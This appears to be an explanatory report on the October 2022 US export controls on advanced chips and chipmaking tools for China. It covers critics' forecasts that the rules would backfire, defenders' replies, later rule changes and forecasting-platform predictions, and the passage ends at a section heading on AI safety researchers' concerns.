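# Forecasts that the October 2022 chip export controls would backfire

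## What did the October 2022 rules restrict, and what did they have to do with governing AI?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines, parts and expertise for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rules. In the years before, it had relied mostly on blacklisting individual Chinese companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the shift from that approach to controls on whole technologies and on China as a country.

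Critics forecast that the rules would backfire. They said China would build its own chip industry faster, American and allied firms would lose sales and their hold on the supply chain, allies would resent the pressure to join in, and the rivalry between the United States and China would intensify. Defenders expected the rules to keep China years behind in the hardware that modern AI runs on. Some of the people who followed the dispute most closely hoped governments could one day steer AI development through the chips it needs. They wanted to know whether the rules would help or hurt that plan, and had little interest in trade itself.

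### From design to finished chip

The most advanced chips hold tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and engineers lay them out with software called electronic design automation. Within days of the rules, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's analysis *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. It reported that the three companies leading the market for this software, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though Mentor belongs to Siemens of Germany. The leading designers of AI chips were American as well. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia alone had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Part of its dominance came from CUDA, the software platform on which programmers write for Nvidia's chips. A customer who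 leaves Nvidia has to solve again many hard problems that CUDA already solves.

The finished design goes to a chip factory, or fab. Some fabs belong to firms that design their own chips, such as Intel. Others are foundries, which make chips that other firms design; the leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In the fab, a silicon disc called a wafer goes through the same cycle many times. One machine deposits a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film. Inspection tools detect errors along the way. The industry calls each generation of this technology a node and numbers it in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser chips, though they no longer measure any physical length. Lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) or, in the newest type,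 extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints finer lines.

Few firms can afford to make the most advanced chips. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) counted existing and planned capacity as of 2019 and found 94 chipmakers able to work at 180 nm or below, 12 at 16 nm and three at 5 nm. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion. Only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were then making 5 nm chips. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun making small numbers of 14 nm chips, which put it about five years behind. Chinese firms owned 15.2 percent of the world's fab capacity, but only 3 percent when Khan and Flynn weighted capacity by how advanced it was.

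Equipment can account for 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, and its supply is even more concentrated. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the market, and China produced about 2 percent. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold lithography machines that could make chips at 90 nm and below in volume. ASML alone made EUV machines, and none has ever gone to China. The equipment depends on specialised components, many of them American. Allen thought equipment was the most durable US advantage because a Chinese toolmaker without American parts would have to repeat seven decades of work.

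A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. Chipmaking has several, and the October 2022 controls applied to all of them at once.

### The rules, layer by layer

AI chips came first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the main rule, set a test in two parts. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and if its processing score reached 4,800. The score multiplies speed by precision:

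score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several precisions, its highest score counts.

The rules restricted a chip only if it met both conditions. The one about data exchange was meant to distinguish chips for training large AI models from those for uses such as gaming. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap intermediate results and so need fast links, whereas a graphics chip in a games console works more or less alone. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, slowing its links was an obvious way to avoid the restriction. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified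 versions in China as the A800 and H800.

Licence applications for chips above the threshold faced a "presumption of denial", and Allen said the licence requirement was in practice a ban. It covered every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there. It did not cover a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as India, and Allen listed this among the gaps that Washington ought to close. He also expected the government to keep the threshold fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that the permitted chips would fall further behind each year. A separate control barred supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which the rule defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

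TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed most of the trade. The bureau therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreigners make with US technology. A chip from a Taiwanese or Korean fab falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Every advanced fab uses American machines, so Chinese designers of chips above the threshold lost access to foreign foundries as well as foreign chips. The bureau wrote a broader version of the rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. They included seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.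 On Allen's reading, no foreign foundry could now make chips of any kind for these organisations. The bureau had used a similar rule against Huawei in 2020, and Allen credited it with forcing Huawei's chip design arm out of the market for several years.

The next layer concerned fabs in China. Certain advanced tools now needed a licence wherever in the country they were going. Beyond that list, the exporter of any item under US control, however old or ordinary, needed a licence on knowing that it would serve a fab making chips past one of three cut-offs. They appear in plain form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of the same day:

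- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm half-pitch or less, half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring repeated features;
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

License applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinationals' fabs in China got case-by-case review. This concession mattered a good deal to South Korea, whose firms had invested heavily in plants in China.

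Chinese chipmakers had already reached some of these cut-offs. SMIC was producing at 14 nm, and the memory maker YMTC was producing at the NAND threshold. Allen concluded that Washington meant to push Chinese chipmaking back below its existing level and shut down SMIC's 14 nm line. He cautioned that Chinese firms had seen tighter controls coming and had bought far more equipment than the market called for, and that nobody could yet gauge the consequences.

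Because China might build the chipmaking tools it could not buy, the rule also required licences for items, including components, that would be used to develop or produce such tools in China.

Under the last layer, which took effect on 12 October, "US persons" (chiefly American citizens, permanent residents and companies) needed a licence to support the development or production of chips past the cut-offs, even if the goods involved had nothing American in them. Support included shipping such goods, arranging for others to ship them, and servicing them. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial technology to the armed forces, makes it hard for a supplier to tell which chips will end up in weapons programmes. This layer may have affected fabs soonest, because chipmaking tools need constant repair and adjustment, often by the maker's own engineers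 on site, and a fab that loses that support can slow or stop.

The restrictions on equipment took effect immediately, and those on chips followed on 21 October. A temporary licence, valid until 7 April 2023, let non-Chinese companies keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere.

The bureau justified the rules on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that advanced chips help China design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and keep its citizens under surveillance, and that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. It did not cite dangers from AI systems themselves, such as accidents or loss of control.

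### A new goal: the largest possible lead

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a change in the purpose of export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said circumstances had changed and the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He thought that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. The law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), interpreted the October rules as putting this new approach into law.

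The change affects how to score the forecasts. Under a sliding scale, older goods can be sold as the frontier moves, and a Chinese firm that advances one generation while its foreign rivals do the same has not undermined the policy. When the aim is the largest possible lead, success depends on how large the gap is compared with the one another policy would have produced. Nobody can observe that other gap directly, which is the source of much of the later disagreement.

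### Why people who wanted to govern AI cared about chips

Compute governance means steering the development of AI by controlling or monitoring access to advanced chips. The approach is appealing because these chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, and the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, wrote in a policy brief that by controlling the production of advanced chips, the United States and its allies could ensure that AI and similar technologies developed safely and ethically.

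Two and a half years before the October rules, Khan and Flynn had worked out how this might apply to China. They argued that advanced weapons and surveillance systems need state-of-the-art chips, which only firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could make. China was spending heavily to join them, with plans for $150 billion over ten years. It might succeed, but only with imported equipment, nearly all of which came from three democracies. If those countries refused to sell it, China's existing tools would wear out and its advanced fabs would face closure. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, and its quality-weighted share from 3 to 0.2 percent. They expected the equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because the world would still want the same number of chips and fabs elsewhere would buy the tools to make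 them.

Their proposal for using the resulting dependence bears most on the later dispute. They wanted the democracies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. These sales would give Chinese customers less reason to turn to domestic fabs, and if China relied on imports, sellers could deny chips to its military or to makers of surveillance systems while still supplying everyone else. CSET similarly recommended tight controls on equipment, materials and software, and broad permission for commercial chip exports.

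The October rules adopted half of this plan. They withheld equipment, but less of it than Khan and Flynn had proposed, which was to block all lithography machines able to work at 45 nm or finer. Khan and Flynn had also wanted Japan and the Netherlands to act together with the United States, but in October 2022 the United States consulted its allies and acted alone. On chips, the rules did the opposite of what the plan proposed. They barred sales of the best chips to every customer in China, including online retailers as well as weapons laboratories, and so gave up some of the leverage that continued sales would have preserved.

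The best reason for that departure, given in Allen's analysis for CSIS, is that selective refusal had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales stopped, but the university bought the chips through shell companies and used them to build new world-class supercomputers. Allen reasoned that if China fuses its civilian and military sectors, the only workable ban on military use is a ban on all use. This is a single case, and Xeons are ordinary server processors that sell in huge numbers, so it may exaggerate how easily a buyer could hide a large order of AI chips. Still, Khan and Flynn's scheme depended on targeted denial, which had a poor record.

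### Three meanings of "backfire"

To say that the rules would backfire, or did, can mean any of three things:

- More Chinese effort: because of the rules, the Chinese state and Chinese firms put more money, talent and orders into homemade chips than they would have otherwise.
- More Chinese capability: China got further than it would have without the rules.
- A net loss for the United States: with lost sales, strained alliances and spent leverage on one side and any gain in security on the other, the country ended up worse off than if it had never issued them.

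People often move from one of these claims to another, but one can be true without the others. Effort is the easiest to document but the least conclusive, because a government can spend heavily on chips and get few that work. A claim about capability requires a comparison with what China would have achieved without the October rules, and China would have kept building its chip industry anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's 2014 national chip policy already aimed at world leadership in every part of the supply chain by 2030. The rules could also strengthen Chinese chipmaking while weakening Chinese AI. If Chinese AI companies lose access to a million Nvidia chips and order a quarter of a million from domestic fabs, Chinese chipmakers gain a customer they would not otherwise have had, but Chinese AI developers have much less computing power than before. The United States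 could suffer a net loss through lost revenue and annoyed allies even if China gained nothing. Conversely, Washington might accept a somewhat stronger Chinese chip industry in exchange for delaying Chinese AI by several years.

### Later rules

The October 2022 controls were only the first version. These are the main changes that followed:

- October 2023: the bureau brought the A800 and H800 under control by judging chips on total processing performance and on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area.
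- December 2024: it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need in order to run at full speed, along with more types of chipmaking equipment. It extended the foreign direct product rule to such equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop it.
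- Spring and summer 2025: the government first required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and then in August approved sales to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: the bureau withdrew, with effect from the end of the year, the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix had imported American equipment for their fabs in China.
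- January 2026: President Trump had announced on 8 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury, that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to China for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It set a performance ceiling of 21,000, on essentially the scale where the 2022 line had stood at 4,800, and capped shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
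- November 2026: a further rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises, required licences for chips in data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

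## Why did critics expect the rules to speed up China's chip industry, and what did defenders reply?

The forecast that the rules would speed up Chinese chipmaking rests on a claim about how chip companies improve. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained that claim in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), three weeks after the rules came out. He counted himself among the analysts who had warned against a ban this broad, but he covered the reasons it might work just as carefully.

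### Learning from customers and suppliers

Chip designers, fabs and toolmakers improve by working with one another, which Sheehan calls co-engineering. Buyer and seller trade feedback and steadily refine the product together. A fab struggles to improve its chips without good designers as customers, and a toolmaker struggles to improve its machines without good fabs. For example, ASML spent well over a decade on expensive pre-commercial work on EUV lithography, and it could keep going because its future customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team", according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 report by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

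Before October 2022, good Chinese companies had little reason to pair up in this way. Most of the advanced chip designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, so they did not work with the weaker fabs at home. The fabs bought foreign machines whenever they could, so Chinese toolmakers barely got started. Beijing had wanted a domestic supply chain for years, but each company did better by choosing the best supplier, which was usually foreign. Under a ban, the designer has to use the Chinese fab and the fab has to try the Chinese machine, so all of them start to get the feedback they had lacked.

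Sheehan describes the resulting dilemma as a trade-off between limiting China's capabilities and keeping leverage over it. If the United States sells China good chips, Chinese companies and laboratories can do more today, but they stay dependent, and Washington can threaten to cut them off later. If it stops selling, China can do less today but has a strong reason to end its dependence. Officials and analysts had argued over this for years. Supporters of a wide ban pointed to evidence that the Chinese military was buying advanced AI chips through shell companies. Opponents replied that a wide ban would lead China to build its own supply chain sooner. Paul Scharre made a version of their case in 2023 at CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, arguing for keeping China dependent on American technology.

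Gregory Allen, who defended the rules in his analysis for CSIS, explained how the same logic applied to chip design. Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers because Nvidia and AMD sold better products. They could not make better products because they had too few customers to spread their costs over and too few programmers writing software for their chips. Blocking Nvidia's sales would break this circle by sending its Chinese revenue to Chinese designers. Chinese data centres would suffer for a while, but Chinese chip design would become stronger. Allen wrote that Nvidia's investors also worried that its former customers might band together to build an alternative to CUDA, which could then reduce Nvidia's sales worldwide. He called the critics' reasoning sound but objected that they had formed it in September 2022, when only the restrictions on chip sales were public.

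### A toy calculation

Part of this mechanism is what economists call learning by doing. A manufacturer's costs tend to fall as it gains experience, often by a similar percentage each time its total output to date doubles. The following numbers are invented and describe no real company. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost of a chip by 20 percent. Then after *n* doublings:

unit cost = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

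A hypothetical Chinese firm has made 10,000 AI chips at a cost of 100 each, while a foreign rival sells an equally good chip for 60. Chinese buyers who can get the foreign chip will choose it. A ban then diverts the rival's orders to the Chinese firm, bringing its total output to 80,000 chips. That output has doubled three times, and if each doubling cuts the cost per chip by 20%, the cost has fallen to 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51. The firm can undercut the foreign chip and could keep its customers even if Washington lifted the ban.

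A firm that has made few chips can double its cumulative output quickly. The Chinese firm needed to make 70,000 more chips to double its output three times, whereas a rival that had already made a million would need to make seven million more. Critics therefore thought diverted orders would help Chinese firms far more than the same orders had helped Nvidia.

The calculation also assumes that the firm can get its 80,000 chips made, that the fab has the machines and spare parts to make them, and that the foreign chip does not improve in the meantime. Defenders of the rules attacked these assumptions.

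### The bet on parts and people

Sheehan read the new restrictions on machine parts and American staff as a bet by an administration that accepted the ban would push Chinese companies to work together. On this reading, it expected the loss of parts and skilled staff to hurt those companies more than the new partnerships could help them.

He thought the loss of parts and the loss of staff were both serious. The parts include precision lasers and mirrors that often come from a single firm in the United States or an allied country. Chipmaking also depends on skills that engineers build up over decades and cannot write down in a manual. American, Korean and Taiwanese engineers had been taking well-paid jobs in China, much as experienced engineers had once helped Taiwan build its industry. When the rules came out, leading toolmakers stopped servicing machines in Chinese fabs.

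The toy calculation can show what the bet amounts to. Suppose that losing foreign parts and expertise doubles the Chinese firm's costs at every stage:

| Chips made to date | Unit cost with learning alone | Unit cost if lost parts and staff double it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 80 | 160 |
| 40,000 | 64 | 128 |
| 80,000 | 51 | 102 |

With the penalty, three doublings bring the firm back to about where it began. A smaller penalty or a longer run of orders would leave it ahead. Both camps accepted that the ban would cause some learning and some damage, but they disagreed about how much of each, which nobody had measured in 2022.

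How much Chinese toolmakers learn from the forced partnerships depends on the fabs they work with. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese fabs are younger and less experienced than the ones ASML worked with. Their engineers may be less able to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step, and low yields leave them fewer good wafers to test with. After the controls, diverted orders seem to have helped most where Chinese suppliers were already close to good enough. Chinese fabs bought many more Chinese machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, so the mechanism Sheehan described did operate there. In lithography they mostly held back, because ASML machines gave higher yields and worked faster where fabs could still use them. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a home-grown lithography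 machine in its fab.

### Sheehan's timetable and the satellite precedent

Sheehan expected the effects to change over time. For the next one to three years, he expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. As Chinese firms used up their stockpiles, they would probably have to fall back on older generations of chips. In four to ten years, the effects would still be deep, though China would probably begin to find other sources of tools and parts. Beyond that, he called the effects deeply uncertain. If China's toolmakers, fabs and designers survived the early years together, they might become strong and out of reach of American controls.

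Sheehan forecast that the controls would hurt China early and backfire later, if at all, an order that people who cite Sheehan as a critic can easily miss. A Chinese chip industry in visible trouble in 2024 would therefore have fitted both Sheehan's warning and the administration's hopes.

Sheehan expected the new supplies of the middle period to come mainly from foreign companies rather than Chinese ones. These companies would redesign their products without American parts so that American law no longer reached them. Industry insiders had reportedly begun planning for this after the earlier restrictions on Huawei, and some estimated that a fab outside the United States and free of its restrictions would take four to six years to build. If foreign companies made this change, the United States would lose control of a chokepoint to companies in, say, Japan or Germany, and China would benefit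 without inventing anything itself.

His precedent was the satellite industry. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues more generally that other countries respond to controls by building their own industries or finding substitutes, and that the American loss of market share is often permanent.

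The satellite figures show that American sellers lost a striking amount of ground to foreign ones, which is a loss for the United States. They do not show that the countries Washington meant to restrict became better at building satellites, so they support a narrower claim than critics sometimes make from them. Other causes probably account for some of the fall, because Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter munitions rules only in 1999, four years after the figures begin. Satellites also differ from chips in that a rival satellite maker needed to replace a limited set of American components, whereas every advanced fab in 2022 depended on American machines at many separate steps.

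### What industry predicted

Much of the early criticism concerned American losses more than Chinese gains. Three weeks before the rules, Bresnick and Sher argued in ChinaFile, an online magazine, that a ban on tools for making chips below 14 nm could be self-defeating. China was the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and profits there paid for American research. The ban might affect 25 to 30 percent of sales at Applied Materials, a leading American toolmaker, and chip firms had tended to cut research when revenue fell. This is the learning argument in reverse, because American toolmakers would improve more slowly after losing their biggest group of customers.

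History also partly supported Bresnick and Sher. Mao Zedong said in 1958 that the American trade embargo had forced China to work out its own solutions. The Soviet Union cut China off from its missile and nuclear technology in the 1960s, and China went on to develop both. Its space programme improved after American cooperation ended in the 1990s. But Bresnick and Sher did not forecast the same for chips, because China had less than 1 percent of the market for design software, tools and materials despite years of subsidies. SMIC had made a 7 nm chip with older DUV machines, as the analysis firm TechInsights reported that July, but they thought this might well be its last breakthrough. They opposed wider controls because the existing ones were working. Their view of what China could achieve was closer to the defenders' view than to Sheehan's long-run warning.

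Nine days before the rules were published, the engineer Kumar (2022) forecast in *Chip bans on countries like China will hurt the U.S* that such bans would hurt the United States more than they helped and would not stop advanced technology from spreading.

Within a week of the rules, Inquirer Business' *China faces its 'Sputnik' moment as US export curbs deal a blow* (2022), a Reuters analysis, quoted an employee of a foreign equipment company in China whose managers had told staff to relax for a couple of months. Industry sources said the lull gave Chinese toolmakers an opening. Economists at Citi wrote that the break could become China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite launch that set off a surge of American research spending. The experts Reuters interviewed were less sure that effort would bring results. They put Chinese toolmakers four to five years behind their foreign rivals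 and doubted that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in commercial quantities.

Jimmy Goodrich, vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby for American chipmakers, said that because allies had not joined, the rules harmed American industry without helping the government reach its goal. He was describing a net loss for the United States and made no prediction about Chinese progress. His remark appears in Li's *U.S. chip export restrictions against China likely to backfire*, an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. The article also cites a 2020 estimate by Boston Consulting Group that American chip firms could lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37 percent of their revenue. That estimate assumed a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers. The October rules did not restrict most chips, so the estimate is an upper limit on their cost and a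 poor forecast of it.

The best-known predictions came from two chief executives. In January 2023, Peter Wennink of ASML told Bloomberg, in an interview that The Edge Malaysia published, that if Chinese companies could not buy foreign machines, "they will develop them themselves". He said this would take time, but "ultimately they will get there". Four months later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that if China could not buy from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves". The Washington Examiner also reported Huang's remark in *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023).

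Both companies had money at stake. ASML earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China, and its sales there had doubled between 2019 and 2021. When Wennink gave the interview, Washington was pressing the Dutch government to restrict more of ASML's machines. He had already complained to a Dutch newspaper that the company "has already sacrificed", the South China Morning Post reported. The immediate danger to ASML was perhaps modest. A Citi analyst told Fortune (2023) that a ban on its most advanced DUV machines would not meaningfully change its long-term growth. Nvidia was more exposed, since about a quarter of its $26.9 billion annual revenue came from China. Huang later called the controls "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*), a month after new licence rules had led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of stock.

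These two men knew their Chinese customers well, but they also had an interest in the outcome. That interest does not make their forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to examine them closely, and the two men committed themselves to little. They also used almost the same words to make quite different claims. Chinese companies already designed AI chips that competed with Nvidia's, though poorly, and needed somewhere to make them. No Chinese company sold anything that competed with ASML's advanced machines, and in 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

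### What Chinese commentators predicted

Chinese writers often used the word "backfire", and the state press had an obvious reason to tell foreign readers that American pressure would fail. Li's article in *Beijing Review* based its case on lost American sales, reluctant allies and the departure of Chinese scientists from the United States. Yang Shuiqing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom Li interviewed, said that Washington was trying to stop China's own chip industry from progressing. Neither Li nor Yang forecast that the rules would speed up China's chip industry.

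Zhang Hexun, a columnist for the trade publication *EE Times China*, argued that the American ban was hurting American chip firms and pushing China towards self-reliance faster, according to a summary by China Policy, a firm that follows Chinese policy debates. He also thought China might one day ban exports of its own technology in return. As evidence of urgency, he cited China's goal of making 70 percent of its own chips by 2025, up from 16.7 percent in 2021. He added that Chinese chip companies had raised nearly $9 billion in venture capital in 2021, compared with $1.3 billion in the United States, and that 23,000 new chip companies had registered in China that year, almost double the previous year's number.

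These figures reflect a great deal of Chinese effort, all of it before October 2022. The 70 percent target dates from 2015. Earlier American measures, especially those against Huawei, may have caused some of the 2021 boom, and Zhang himself credited the worldwide chip shortage, which created openings for local suppliers. Any estimate of how much Chinese effort the October rules prompted has to subtract this already steep trend. Zhang also conceded that the main bottlenecks remained, including lithography machines and wafer materials.

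### What the defenders expected

Allen answered the critics by pointing to the rest of the supply chain. A Chinese designer that took over Nvidia's customers would still need a fab, the fab would need machines, and without American parts the machine makers would be "starting from scratch". Allen saw one way around the controls, which he called complicated, expensive and risky. Chinese companies could design the chips in China, pirate older design software, and manufacture on older machines. Huawei had announced a similar plan that year. Allen thought the restrictions on tools and parts would block this route too.

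Allen also answered critics who said that Washington was using its leverage too early. He replied that it was using some of that power "in order to invest in its future". On his reading, the administration believed that China would eventually have caught up if left alone. If so, the leverage would have disappeared anyway and was not worth saving. Allen's reply depends heavily on this premise, and Sheehan's argument implies the opposite, that continued sales kept China from catching up.

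Allen did expect China to respond. Shenzhen was already subsidising companies that bought Chinese or open-source alternatives to American design software. He warned that China might turn to older chips, at 28 nm and above, which still go into cars, aircraft and washing machines. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had risen from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, mostly in these older chips.

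Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf gave the question of timing its fullest treatment in December. Rasser was a former CIA officer who, like Scharre, worked at CNAS, and Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department until 2017. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) questioned the claim that the United States would have had more leverage if it had waited. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a cut-off some years later might have hurt China much more. Rasser and Wolf doubted this because nobody can reliably forecast the progress of a country that hides it. The cost of computing also gives researchers a strong motive to find methods that need less of it, and Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad, which the rules did not forbid.

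The last of these reasons also weakens the case for the ban. If Chinese developers could rent the chips they could no longer buy, Washington would have gained less by waiting, but the ban would also achieve less.

Rasser and Wolf agreed with critics that the rules would strengthen Beijing's wish to depend less on others; they had little doubt of it. But they denied that the wish would be enough, writing that China "cannot will its way to autarky". They argued that it had fallen well short of its 2015 targets, that corruption had plagued the industry, and that it lacked tools, parts, talent and knowledge that money alone could not supply. The available figures give this some support. Boston Consulting Group had estimated in 2021 that a country would need at least $1 trillion in extra investment to build a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2022 that China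 was preparing a support package worth about $143 billion.

They expected the restriction on American staff to do the most damage because it affected production lines that were already running. Foreign-born engineers and executives were responsible for much of China's progress, and many of them held American passports or green cards. Li reported that the *Wall Street Journal* had counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. But Japanese and Dutch engineers without American passports or green cards could keep working. Rasser and Wolf also warned that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could supply substitutes for the banned American machines as early as 2023 unless their governments stopped them. They saw a realistic danger that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and described the rules as a calculated risk.

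Jordan Schneider, who writes a newsletter on China and technology, made the boldest forecast among the defenders. In an essay that he excerpted in ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, he allowed that SMIC might have made small runs of 7 nm chips, but wrote that making them at scale without American technology would be impossible "for perhaps a decade or more". He argued that decades of research spending and constant feedback between users and makers of design software and tools had put the leaders so far ahead that the chokepoints would last into the medium term. Sheehan and other critics expected a ban to create such feedback inside China, but Schneider thought the feedback the leaders already had would keep outsiders from catching up.

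A reader disputed this in a comment below the newsletter. Ten years seemed too long to the reader, because TSMC had introduced 7 nm chips in 2018 and was only just moving to 3 nm, and SMIC already had some 7 nm capability. The reader suggested checking the assumptions behind the rules every six months. This turned out to be good advice, because within a year Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC.

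### Forecasts with a date or a number

Few of these predictions could be proved wrong. Wennink said "ultimately" and Huang gave no date, so no Chinese setback could refute them. Allen described how hard progress would be for China but not how long it would take. Sheehan gave dates but no quantities, and his word "devastating" has no agreed measure. Rasser and Wolf's warning had a date, 2023, but applied only if Japan and the Netherlands did nothing. Schneider's forecast is the easiest to check because he named a specific technology and a date of about 2032, though he did not define "at scale" and qualified the date with "perhaps".

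Forecasting platforms, where many people assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, might have filled the gap. When the rules came out, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, had a question open on whether Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, would list a new machine on its website in 2022. Sixty forecasters took part. Their final estimate was 3 percent, and the company listed none, according to the archived question, *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022). This is some evidence about the state of Chinese lithography in 2022, but almost none about the effect of rules that were then weeks old.

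An older question is more useful because forecasters answered it before the rules existed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021), which closed in April 2022, collected predictions of how much of SMIC's revenue would come from chips at 28 nm or finer. Forecasters expected the share to roughly double, from about 12 percent in late 2021 to about 24 percent in late 2024, with an 80 percent chance that the later figure would fall between 13 and 39 percent. This is an imperfect baseline for growth without the October rules, because the forecasters may have allowed for new American controls and the measure combines 28 nm chips with 7 nm ones.

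In March 2023 Metaculus, another forecasting platform, opened the question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023). By 2025 the median answer was November 2027, but only 27 people had taken part. The AI Futures Project objects to the wording because a single working prototype might satisfy it many years before any fab could use such machines in bulk. The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoided this problem in *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), which set a standard of at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. RAND chose not to score the answers.

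Metaculus forecasters have been much more optimistic than Schneider was about China's prospects in finished chips. On a list of questions from 2024, they gave a 98 percent chance that a Chinese fab would reach volume production at 5 nm or below before 2030. In 2026 they still gave 85 percent. On the same list, they gave a 40 percent chance that chips covered by the 2022 controls would be exported to China by 2026, and a 60 percent chance by 2032, so many of them doubted that Washington would keep the restrictions in place.

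The sharpest testable disagreement is over when China will use EUV in production. In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* put the chance of this happening before 2033 at 87 percent. The AI Futures Project took the time that ASML and its partners had needed, added it to several possible starting dates for China's effort, and got dates between 2037 and 2044 for commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines. It offers these dates as baselines to adjust, since China can copy a known design, hire ASML's former staff and draw on state money. Even so, for the Metaculus forecast to come true, China would have to finish at least four years before the earliest of those dates.

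## What did AI safety and AI policy researchers fear at the time?

The leverage that Sheehan described also mattered to people who hoped to govern AI through chips. Some of them feared that the October 2022 controls would use it up years before it was most needed.

### Scharre's case for waiting

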